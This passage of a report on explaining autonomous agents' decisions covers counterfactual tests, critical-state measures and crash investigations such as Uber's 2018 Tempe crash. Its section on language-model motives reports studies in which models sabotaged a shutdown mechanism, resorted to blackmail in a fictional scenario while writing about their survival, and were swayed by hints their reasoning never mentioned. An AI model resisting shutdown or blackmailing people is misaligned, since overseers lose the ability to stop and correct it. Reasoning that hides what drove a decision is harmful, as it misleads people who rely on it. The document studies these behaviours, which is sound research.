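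In simulations, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for a moon landing, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a table and 0.906 for street navigation. Versions without the changed surroundings, or without the sampled weights, learned more slowly or ended up less accurate. With 25 human participants, who each answered six questions per task, the median correlation was 0.97 for the coffee task and 0.78 for navigation, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for a method that used random paths in random surroundings.

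The researchers told the participants what to prefer, such as routes that avoid asphalt roads, so that there was a correct answer to compare with. People's own preferences may be less consistent.

Tung and colleagues designed CRED to learn what a person wants, but an investigator could test a trained agent in a similar way, by placing it in designed situations and recording its choices. This would work only if the agent's trade-off stayed the same in situations unlike those it trained on.

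### Testing the motives of a language model

A language-model agent may have no numerical objectives when it acts. Its instructions might be to deliver on time and be careful, without specifying how much delay a given risk justifies. The investigator can still change one suspected motive, keep everything else the same, and check whether the decision changes.

Suppose a language model drives the delivery robot, and the investigator suspects that a deadline in its instructions made it keep its speed. In this invented example, the investigator reruns the same crossing 100 times with each version of the instructions:

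| Instructions | Runs in which the robot keeps its speed |
|---|---|
| Original, with the deadline | 90 |
| Deadline removed | 30 |
| Unrelated sentence of the same length removed | 88 |

The deadline clearly mattered. The third row is a check that the effect didn't come merely from shortening the text. The investigator could also vary how tight the deadline is to find the point at which the robot usually slows down, which is the closest equivalent to a switching weight.

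Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a test of this kind. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working through a series of maths problems. This might suggest a drive to survive, but shutting down would also have prevented the models from finishing their task. The DeepMind team varied the instructions and the timing, and ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

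| Version | Model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted the other 93% of episodes as non-compliance, a category that covered any other action, from sabotaging the shutdown to trying to save results or submit answers early.

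The model stopped resisting once there was no conflict with the task, which suggests that it was trying to finish its work. The test that added a threat of replacement is weaker evidence against a survival motive. The team added the threat only to instructions that already produced full compliance, so the test could detect only a motive strong enough to override a clear order. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test, because a weak motive could have lowered that figure. Even 1,000 episodes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

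The model may not have believed the shutdown was real, either. Its reasoning mentioned that the message might be part of the puzzle in a third of the non-compliant episodes without an advance instruction, and in 89% of those with one.

In the later discussion, one critic argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the behaviour to worry about, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. On this view, the clear instructions outweighed that reasoning but did not remove it. A defender of the findings replied that wanting to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment gives no additional evidence of such a tendency. Both interpretations fit the table, because an instruction that reverses a decision must outweigh the opposing motives, but the reversal doesn't show how strong those motives were.

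A later study by Palisade, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covered 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. It confirmed that the strength and clarity of the instruction affected whether models resisted. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, which sets an agent's general rules, than when it appeared in the user's message. An investigator who both rewords and moves an instruction could therefore mistake an effect of the new position for an effect of the new wording.

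### Testing the reasons a model gives

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Before inferring a model's motives from this reasoning, investigators can test whether a written reason influenced the decision, much as they would look for the decisive step in a run.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures the importance of each sentence in a model's reasoning by replacing it. The model continues 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. The runs from just before it often produce nearly the same sentence again, so the paper keeps only those in which the new sentence has a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the divergence between the final answers in the two groups.

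On difficult maths problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations. A cruder test, in which the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, made calculations seem most important because they produced the answer. But the plan had largely determined which calculations the model would do.

A model can also return to an idea after the investigator removes it, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) keeps resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning. The paper tests this on a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Four models had written sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing these sentences took about one to four attempts and barely changed the final decision. The divergence was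 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points if there were only two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

The stated wish to survive therefore did not drive the decision. But the researchers removed sentences about survival and left the threat in the scenario, and a model could respond to the threat without writing about it. Testing the motive itself would require changing the scenario, as the DeepMind team did with shutdown.

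The result also depends on how the investigator changes the reasoning. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the models often ignored them, and the decisions changed little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An investigator who tried only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that ethical concerns made no difference.

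### Influences the reasoning leaves out

Conversely, written reasoning can omit something that did influence the decision. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they found a piece of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor.

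They then copied the beginning of this reasoning into a version of the question without the hint and let the model continue. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. The hint had biased many small decisions, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The written reasoning influenced the answer, but a reader could not have learned from it why it favoured that answer.

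The researchers found a related pattern when a model decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview. They changed only the name on each CV, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Sentences calling an applicant overqualified pushed the model towards rejection, and the name affected which arguments the model tended to write. A stated reason can therefore contribute to a decision even when the model's choice of that reason depends on something it never mentions.

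## Critical states and the limits of explanation there

An investigator can't test every decision in a long journey, so many methods look first for critical states, the few situations in which the choice of action greatly changes the expected result. These seem the natural places to search for the cause of an accident. Researchers define critical states differently, however, and so can identify different moments. Explanations of decisions made close to danger also have several weaknesses.

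### Rival definitions

HIGHLIGHTS is a program that makes short video summaries of an agent's behaviour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the value of the best action with the average value instead. They also offer a definition that needs only the policy. It counts a state as critical if the agent's choice there has low entropy, meaning little randomness. This suits agents trained to act as randomly as they can without losing much reward. If an agent always takes its top action, its choices have zero entropy everywhere, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable in practice.

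In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) calculate the variance of each state's action values, weighting every action equally, and call the 10% of states with the highest variance critical. In the game Breakout, a frame in which the paddle is already certain to hit the ball is not critical.

In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2019), a person scores each state from 0 to 1 for how much the choice of action matters. In a shooting game, every state before the shot scores 1 and every state after it scores 0, because the player can no longer affect the bullet.

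Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, asked people to label states as dangerous or safe and trained a network to imitate them. They argue that differences between action values can make a safe state look dangerous and a dangerous one look safe. A car following another at a safe distance, with traffic on both sides, has only one good action, so its action values differ greatly even though the car is safe. Just before an unavoidable crash, every action is about equally bad, so the values hardly differ.

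They then used the trained network to guide a search for crashes by a simulated highway driver. In one scenario, the median share of unsafe moments in these crashes was 32%, compared with 21% for a search guided by the distance to the car ahead. A search guided by action values did only slightly better than the one guided by distance. The labels therefore seem good at finding danger. But a state is also dangerous when the robot will hit someone whatever it does, and no decision made in that state can explain the collision.

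### The empty road

Huang and colleagues give an empty highway as an example of a non-critical state, because it hardly matters whether the car keeps its speed, slows a little or steers slightly. The formulas classify this state as non-critical only if they exclude absurd actions.

Suppose the delivery robot is on a straight, empty pavement. Its four ordinary actions have penalties of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. It could also steer into a wall, which has a penalty of 200.

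| Measure | Empty pavement, ordinary actions | Empty pavement, wall included | Blind crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 | 200 | 8.2 |
| Best against average | 0.5 | 40.4 | 3.1 |
| Standard deviation across actions | 0.4 | 79.8 | 3.7 |

With the wall on the list of actions, the empty pavement looks far more critical than the blind crossing. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. They suggest using variance instead, but it has the same problem here. Comparing the best action with the average works better when sensible actions greatly outnumber absurd ones. Even with 50 sensible actions, the pavement would score about 4.4, still more than the crossing.

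Another option is to weight each action by how often the agent takes it. If the robot turned into the wall once in a million times, the standard deviation on the pavement would fall to about 0.4. But this weighting hides habitual mistakes. The robot always keeps its speed at the blind crossing, so the weighted variance there is zero. It seems better for the investigator to list the actions a competent driver might consider and publish the list with the result.

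### Two recent refinements

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) multiplied the gap between the best and worst actions by a second factor. They tried several factors and preferred one that uses the value of the agent's current state to estimate how close the agent is to its goal. They then ranked whole runs by their average score. In a simulated moon landing, the top five runs earned an average of 207 points in 319 steps. When runs were ranked by the gap alone, the top five averaged 117 points and ran until the time limit of 1,000 steps.

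The researchers also went through the best run, forced a different action at each state, and let the agent continue from there. Every alternative earned less than the original run, whereas some alternatives to the run chosen by the gap alone earned more than that run did.

This comparison favours the new measure, because a score that includes expected reward tends to select runs with high rewards. The method shows why a good run was good, unlike an accident investigation. Clifford F and colleagues note that the method reveals less about a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all alike, and suggest examining a few critical states within one run instead.

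Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, look for critical states in language models that use tools. Their aim is to find the response that would benefit most from training. They require three things:

- A score for the response must capture how it affects success at the task.
- Some possible response must score better than a reference model's usual one.
- The expected score must differ among the responses the model actually gives.

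The third condition is easy to misjudge because success also depends on later events. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two actions and half of its runs succeed. Each action may lead to success half the time, in which case the choice makes no difference to the chance of success. The overall success rate would be the same if one action always led to success and the other always led to failure, but then the choice would determine the outcome.

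Chen and colleagues distinguish these cases by nested sampling. They fix the conversation up to one point, draw several responses, and continue from each response several times. Differences between the responses' average scores measure the effect of the choice, while differences among continuations of the same response measure later chance. In one group of runs, the model correctly declined to act every time, yet some runs succeeded and others failed. A check that looked only for mixed results would have flagged that response as important.

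They tested the method on Gemma 4, an open model, with tasks in which a tool or a piece of information was missing at first. They trained the model on one response at a time:

| What was missing | Response trained | Variance due to the choice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After it became available | 0.027 | +14.3 points |
| Tool | Before | 0.010 | −4.5 points |
| Information | Before it arrived | 0.036 | +3.8 points |
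| Information | After | 0.000 | +1.0 point |

In both kinds of task, training helped more at the response where the choice mattered more. This is better evidence than a ranking alone, because the researchers intervened and measured the result. But there were only two comparisons, and the two lower-ranked responses had one training run each.

### When the choice comes too late

Suppose that someone steps out at the blind crossing one second after the robot has decided to keep its speed. The robot now chooses again:

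| Action | Chance of collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.95 | 0.95 × 200 = 190 |
| Brake | 0.85 | 0.85 × 200 + 4 = 174 |

The robot brakes but probably still hits the person. It would brake at any weight above 40 seconds per collision (4/0.10), so raising the weight from its current 200 would not change its decision.

The gap between the two actions is 16 at the second decision and 8.2 at the first. An investigator who looks for the largest gap would therefore pick the second decision, although only the first could have spared the person. The other two measures also rank the second decision higher, with scores of 8 each against 3.1 and 3.7. Du and Driggs-Campbell's point that the gap shrinks before a crash holds only when the outcome is almost settled. Here the penalty for a collision is so large that a small remaining difference in its probability creates a larger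 gap than everything at stake in the first decision.

One correction is to measure the share of the risk that the best action removes. Stopping on the approach removes 95% of it, while braking a second later removes about 11%. Another is to multiply the gap by how good the state still is, as in one variant by Clifford F and colleagues. If a certain collision counts as 0 and a free crossing as 1, the first choice scores 8.2 × 0.98 = 8.0 and the second 16 × 0.13 = 2.1. This puts the two moments in the right order, but the variant did little better than the plain gap in the moon landing. It would also still rank the empty pavement with its wall above both moments.

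The extreme case is what roboticists call an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines this as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so an agent that drives twice as fast reaches the point where it can no longer stop in time four times as far from the obstacle.

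The robot is not quite in such a state at its second choice, because braking leaves a 15% chance of avoiding a collision. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues handle such cases in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* by giving each state the probability of collision under the best available manoeuvre. By this measure, the approach to the crossing scores 0.001 and the second choice 0.85, while only an inevitable collision scores 1. The score depends on how people are expected to react. If the person might jump back, the true probability is lower than one calculated as if they would ignore the robot.

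A failed search doesn't prove that a collision was inevitable, because a computer can try only a limited number of manoeuvres. The same applies to the crashes for which ACTER found no answer. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that most approximations are either too cautious or fail to give proper guarantees.

Simple tests can still roughly separate avoidable collisions from inevitable ones. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a simulated crash as avoidable if, at some sampled moment shortly before it, the car had either five metres of room to the side or enough room ahead to stop. By this test, about 40% of crashes were avoidable in one configuration and 80% to 84% in two others. Room to the side doesn't guarantee a safe escape, but even the lowest share of inevitable crashes, around 16%, is too large for an investigator to ignore.

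### Values of actions the agent has rarely tried

A well-trained agent rarely gets close to a collision, and it has even less experience with alternatives to its usual response in those situations, so its estimates of those alternatives may be poor.

If the robot had tried braking only 20 times in the later state, the standard error of its estimated collision chance would be about 0.08, or 16 points at the designers' weight. That is as large as the gap between braking and keeping speed. Reducing the error to 1.6 points would take about 2,000 attempts.

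Looking for the largest gap makes this worse. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, so errors tend to widen it, and some of the top-ranked states may be those with the worst estimates. Amir and Amir also warn that an agent that performs poorly may not recognize the states people would consider important, and they suggest combining the judgements of several agents.

An accurate estimate of whether a state is safe can still lead to the wrong action there. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) describes a neural network that learned which states were safe for a small flying robot. In a large test area, for which the network was trained fairly briefly, more than 99% of the states it classed as safe were safe. But when the robot followed the network's safety policy, it collided when starting from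 13% of them.

A risk predictor can also get the timing wrong. *SAFER* (2026) tested a learned risk predictor on 450 recorded collisions and found that it predicted they would happen later than they did. An investigator who relied on such predictions might conclude that the last chance to prevent a collision came later than it really did.

With a simulator, the investigator can avoid relying on the agent's own estimates by restoring the state, forcing each action many times and counting the collisions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find dangerous states that the agent seldom reaches on its own. Frost and colleagues pause a run at a random point, let a second policy steer the agent somewhere unfamiliar, and then return control to the original policy. Because the second policy uses only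 valid actions, the agent can reach every state in which it is tested. They programmed this second policy by hand for a simple grid, and a realistic road would need one that could learn.

### When a tenth of a second reverses the answer

If the robot travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², it needs one metre to stop. It will stop in time for a person who steps out 1.1 metres ahead but hit one who steps out 0.9 metres ahead. The robot covers the 20 centimetres between those points in a tenth of a second at full speed. If its log gives positions only to within 10 centimetres, it may be impossible to tell from the log whether braking would have worked.

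The same arithmetic applies to cars. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into recorded road scenes, between half a second and two seconds ahead of the vehicle. They checked separately for cases in which braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision. Braking at that rate, a car half a second from an obstacle at its current speed can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 29 km/h. With one second, the limit is about 58 km/h. At 40 km/h, the fastest speed in the test, immediate hard braking would therefore prevent a collision one second away but not one half a second away.

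The critical decision can also come at a different point when the agent changes. For tasks with a missing tool, Chen and colleagues' method selected the response Gemma gave after the tool became available. With another model, Nemotron, they trained the response before the tool became available and gained 4.4 points. Investigators should therefore be careful about applying a finding to an agent's next version.

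A single replay doesn't show how sensitive the outcome is to small changes in conditions. It's better to repeat the replay with positions, timing and braking strength varied within their measurement errors, and to report how often the alternative action works. If braking prevents the collision in 60% of these replays, "braking would have prevented it" is too strong a conclusion.

### "Safety" as the answer to everything

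When the robot brakes, the reward difference between braking and keeping speed is +20 for collisions and −4 for time, so the shortest sufficient explanation is that it braked for safety. That explanation would be equally true if the robot had approached too fast, if it had detected the person late, or if its brakes were worn, because the collision term is large enough to outweigh the time term whatever had gone wrong before.

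On the approach, by contrast, the two terms were similar (4 for time and 3 for collisions), so the comparison revealed a real trade-off. This is another reason to examine the earlier decision.

Dividing the collision term can also help. The designers could record risks to pedestrians and cyclists separately, or replace a yes-or-no collision measure with the speed of impact. Theodoridis and colleagues measure impact speed when a driving model hits the object anyway. One model, Alpamayo 1.5, cut its average impact speed by up to 10 km/h in such cases, a benefit that a count of collisions would not show.

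The delivery robot's cost function doesn't account for how severe a collision is. If the robot brakes for the person 0.9 metres ahead, it still hits them, but at about 0.6 m/s instead of 2 m/s, with a tenth of the energy. Both impacts carry a penalty of 200 points, so an explanation based on the cost function would make the late braking look useless in this case.

### Faults that no weight can express

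If the robot fails to detect someone, its estimated collision risk may be almost the same for every action, so even a very heavy weight on collisions will have little effect on which action it chooses.

If poor detection made both of the robot's collision estimates on the approach a hundred times too small, the switching weight for slowing down would rise from 267 seconds of delay per collision to about 26,700, or more than seven hours. A switching weight this implausible is a good reason to check the sensors and predictions first.

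Theodoridis and colleagues' edited scenes can be used to test whether an object affected a driving model's decision. Each scene exists with and without the inserted object, differing only in the pixels that show the object and its shadow. If a model plans the same path in both versions, the object had no effect on its decision. Six driving models built on vision-language or video-generation models reacted weakly to the inserted objects, and sometimes hardly at all. Even in the most favourable case, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe.

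The models' written reasoning helps locate the fault, though it may not reflect everything that influenced the plan. The two Alpamayo models identified inserted pedestrians in their reasoning, but their plans mostly did not respond to them. With inserted cars, the reasoning described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases for one model and 24% for the other. This suggests a different fault, in which the models predicted that the car ahead would keep moving.

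The researchers used edited scenes to retrain only the part of a third model, ReCogDrive, that produces the driving path. The model's braking improved substantially, including for kinds of object that were not in this training. The rest of the model must already have supplied much of the information needed for braking, so the main fault was probably in turning that information into action. Adjusting a weight on safety could not have produced any of these findings.

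### Explanations that arrive after the last chance

The robot had one second between its two choices. The search methods that Gajcin and colleagues compared would need far longer. Even if an explanation appeared instantly, a person would still need time to read it, judge it and act.

Huang and colleagues therefore show people an agent's behaviour in critical states before they use it. They record 10,000 steps, take the most critical 10%, sort these into ten groups of similar states, and show the most critical state from each group. HIGHLIGHTS works similarly, and its tests used five clips of 40 steps each. A passenger who has seen a car mishandle a certain kind of junction can take control before reaching the next one. The definition of a critical state matters here too, because a passenger would learn little about when to step in from a summary full of hopeless situations. In Huang and colleagues'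 driving simulator, the car could only steer and all other traffic was slower, so it often met crashes that it could not avoid.

During a critical event, a warning is more useful than an explanation. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, judge warning systems by whether they sound before a collision becomes unavoidable. In simulated traffic, a system that assumed the worst behaviour from other vehicles detected the largest number of dangerous moments. The most accurate system assumed that other vehicles would keep their speed and direction while its own car took evasive action.

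### Stepping back to a real escape

Yan and colleagues' way of finding the unavoidable moment can also serve as the start of an investigation. The full procedure might look like this:

1. **Find the point of no return.** Work backwards from the collision. At each recorded moment, search for any path that would have avoided it, given how everyone else moved. Yan and colleagues limit the search to what the tyres' grip allows. Their basic version doesn't require the car to stay on the road, so the investigator should add that condition. They also assume that other drivers would not have reacted to the new path, which is reasonable only over a short time. If the search misses an escape, it will place the point of no return too early.
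2. **Continue back to a real escape.** An escape that needs perfect timing is a poor basis for an explanation. The investigator should set a standard in advance, for example that the alternative must work in 90% of replays with small variations and use only information the agent had. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) defines a useful marker on the way, the moment after which two vehicles have only one way left to pass without colliding, such as the first car giving way.
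3. **Test the actions there.** Force each sensible action in a simulator instead of relying on the agent's own values. Record delay, collisions and impact speed separately.
4. **Check what the agent detected and predicted.** Calculate a switching weight only after comparing its estimates with what the simulator shows.
5. **Report a range.** Repeat the analysis with different timings, positions and plausible causal models. If these point to different decisions, the report should name all of them.

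For the delivery robot, the moment after the person walks out fails the second step, because even the best action leaves an 85% chance of collision. The approach to the crossing passes, because slowing there leaves a 0.5% chance. If the robot's estimates were accurate, the report could state that slowing on the approach would have spared the person with probability between 0.75 and 1, and that the robot would have slowed if a collision had counted as more than 267 seconds of delay. For the robot to stop, a collision would have had to count as more than 2,000 seconds. The report should add that the robot braked once the person had walked out, and that giving collisions more weight would not have improved that decision.

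## Road crash investigations worked through

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published findings detailed enough to test several alternative decisions against the recorded events, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

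### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from the left at a place with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as an unknown object |
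| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, directly in the car's path. The software recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | 43 mph | The operator looks up |
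| 0.2 | 41 mph | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The small loss of speed before the impact came mostly from a right turn that the software had planned at the next junction.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It treated an unknown object as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It therefore failed for more than four seconds to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

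*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) describes a similar simulated crash, in which a roadside system mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. One of its counterfactual questions is whether a correct warning would have made the car brake harder. In Tempe, one correct label would probably not have been enough for Uber's software to predict the woman's path. The software did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, so it would have had to classify her as a pedestrian continuously and measure her movement.

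### When the car could still have stopped

The recorded speeds give a rough idea of how hard the car needed to brake to stop in time. When it came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and could have stopped with steady braking of about 0.3 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. It would have needed about 0.4 g at 2.5 seconds before impact, and about 0.9 g at 1.2 seconds, with about 22 metres left.

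The car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching the cap took 1.4 seconds. To stop the car within these limits, the software had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, but it detected the emergency a second after that point.

Removing the suppression of braking would have changed little on its own, although the suppression attracted attention because it looks like a decision to do nothing while a collision approaches. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a collision. The next table shows approximate speeds with the restrictions removed one after another, starting 1.2 seconds before impact.

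| Restrictions removed | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| The one-second suppression | Slightly below 39 mph, with the alarm a second earlier |
| Also the rule against braking only to soften a collision | 32 mph |
| Also the slow build-up, replaced by the faster one Uber adopted later | 23 mph |
| Also the cap of 0.71 g | 15 mph |

With all four changes, the woman would also have had up to half a second longer to get out of the way, so the car might have missed her. Whether the suppression mattered therefore depends partly on how the investigator defines failure. The suppression made little difference to whether the car hit her, but together with the other restrictions it made the impact much faster, and a slower impact might not have killed her.

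### The brakes that Uber had switched off

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software turned this system off whenever the software was driving the car. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

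Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even when the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Varying the woman's movement makes this much stronger evidence than a single replay, but 17 out of 20 can't be read as an 85% probability, because Volvo chose the variations and did not weight them by how likely they were. Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The impact speeds below 10 mph are hard to reconcile with the system's stated maximum speed reduction of 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. From 44 mph, that would leave the car going at least 14 mph.

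An independent test by Thatcham Research, a British organization, supports the general result. Thatcham drove the same car model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, at the speed of the Tempe crash, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber also ran a simulation using its September 2018 software. By then, it had changed how the software tracked objects, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks and altered the braking rules. In the simulation, the software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. This shows that the combined changes would have prevented the collision, but not which of them were necessary. The early braking suggests that better tracking and prediction contributed most.

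### What the one-second suppression was for

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because the software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist, and reacting to each one immediately would have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when the pause began.

Needless hard braking can itself be dangerous. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not say whether false alarms contributed to these.

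Uber did not state this balance as a weight in anything the NTSB published, but its choice implies one. Suppose one alarm in 100 is genuine. Braking immediately is then worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in that one case outweighs 99 needless hard stops, so the decision switches at a weight of 99. The real figure would depend on Uber's rate of false alarms, which the NTSB does not give.

False alarms are a weaker reason for the rule against braking to soften a collision. By the time the rule applied, the software had already spent a second checking that the hazard was real. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable, but it criticized combining the suppression with this rule, which left everything to the operator.

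The conflict between safety and smooth driving also depended on how good the software was. With better tracking, the car could have braked gently several seconds earlier instead of needing an emergency stop. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. This is limited evidence about the original trade-off, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph rather than 45 mph.

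### Several decisive failures

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time.

That estimate seems slightly too strict. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact. But a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed, so an operator could have braked nearly a second later and still stopped. The last chance to stop the car was then about 1.2 seconds before impact, just before she looked up.

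| Change | Would it have prevented the collision? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software tracks the woman and brakes early | Yes | Uber's rerun, and the gentle braking needed |
| The operator watches the road | Very probably | The NTSB's analysis of sight lines and stopping times |
| The Volvo's emergency braking stays on | Probably | Volvo's simulations and the Thatcham test |
| Uber removes only the one-second suppression | Almost certainly not | The software would still not have braked hard |
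| Uber removes every restriction on emergency braking | Uncertain | The calculation above |
| The woman waits for the car to pass | Yes | The car would have had a clear road |

Several of these answers to what would have prevented the death are correct, as in the case of the two agents driving the delivery robot when either precaution would have been enough. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the poor tracking and the operator's distraction each have a degree of responsibility of 1, and so do the disabled brakes if Volvo's simulations are right. The suppression scores at most ½, because removing it could have prevented the collision only along with at least one other change. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) finds two necessary causes in a simpler collision, between an overtaking car and an accelerating oncoming car,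 and leaves the division of blame to the law.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Naming one probable cause is a choice about emphasis, since the software was also a cause by the same counterfactual test.

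The operator's distraction had its own causes. People are poor at supervising a system that rarely fails, and she had completed this route 73 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but seldom checked the recordings, although the checks it did make had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. No simulation can show how likely a second operator would have been to prevent the crash, but the decision to use only one affected every journey.

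*Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) builds a causal model of the crash that includes the operator's training and Uber's procedures, and concludes that it can't attribute accountability unambiguously. The legal outcome did not resolve accountability either. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the civil case out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

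### Replacing the driver instead of the decision

When the NTSB asked what an attentive operator would have done, it kept the road, the car and the pedestrian the same and changed only the operator. This counterfactual can show that a crash was avoidable, but it does not explain why the software acted as it did.

Companies use the same method to judge automated cars. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) examined every case in which a test operator had taken over from the software of Waymo, a robotaxi company. They simulated what the car would have done without the takeover and counted the collisions that would have followed.

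In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) replace the machine with a model of a human driver, called NIEON, that is unimpaired and always watches the conflict. No real group of drivers performs this well, because everyone looks away sometimes. They also simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, and give the model the best of the three results, whereas a real driver would have to choose. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in which the model had to respond to someone else's mistake, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

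NIEON is therefore a demanding standard for reacting to danger. Each comparison starts with another road user doing something surprising, so NIEON is not designed to test whether a driver should have approached more carefully.

### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

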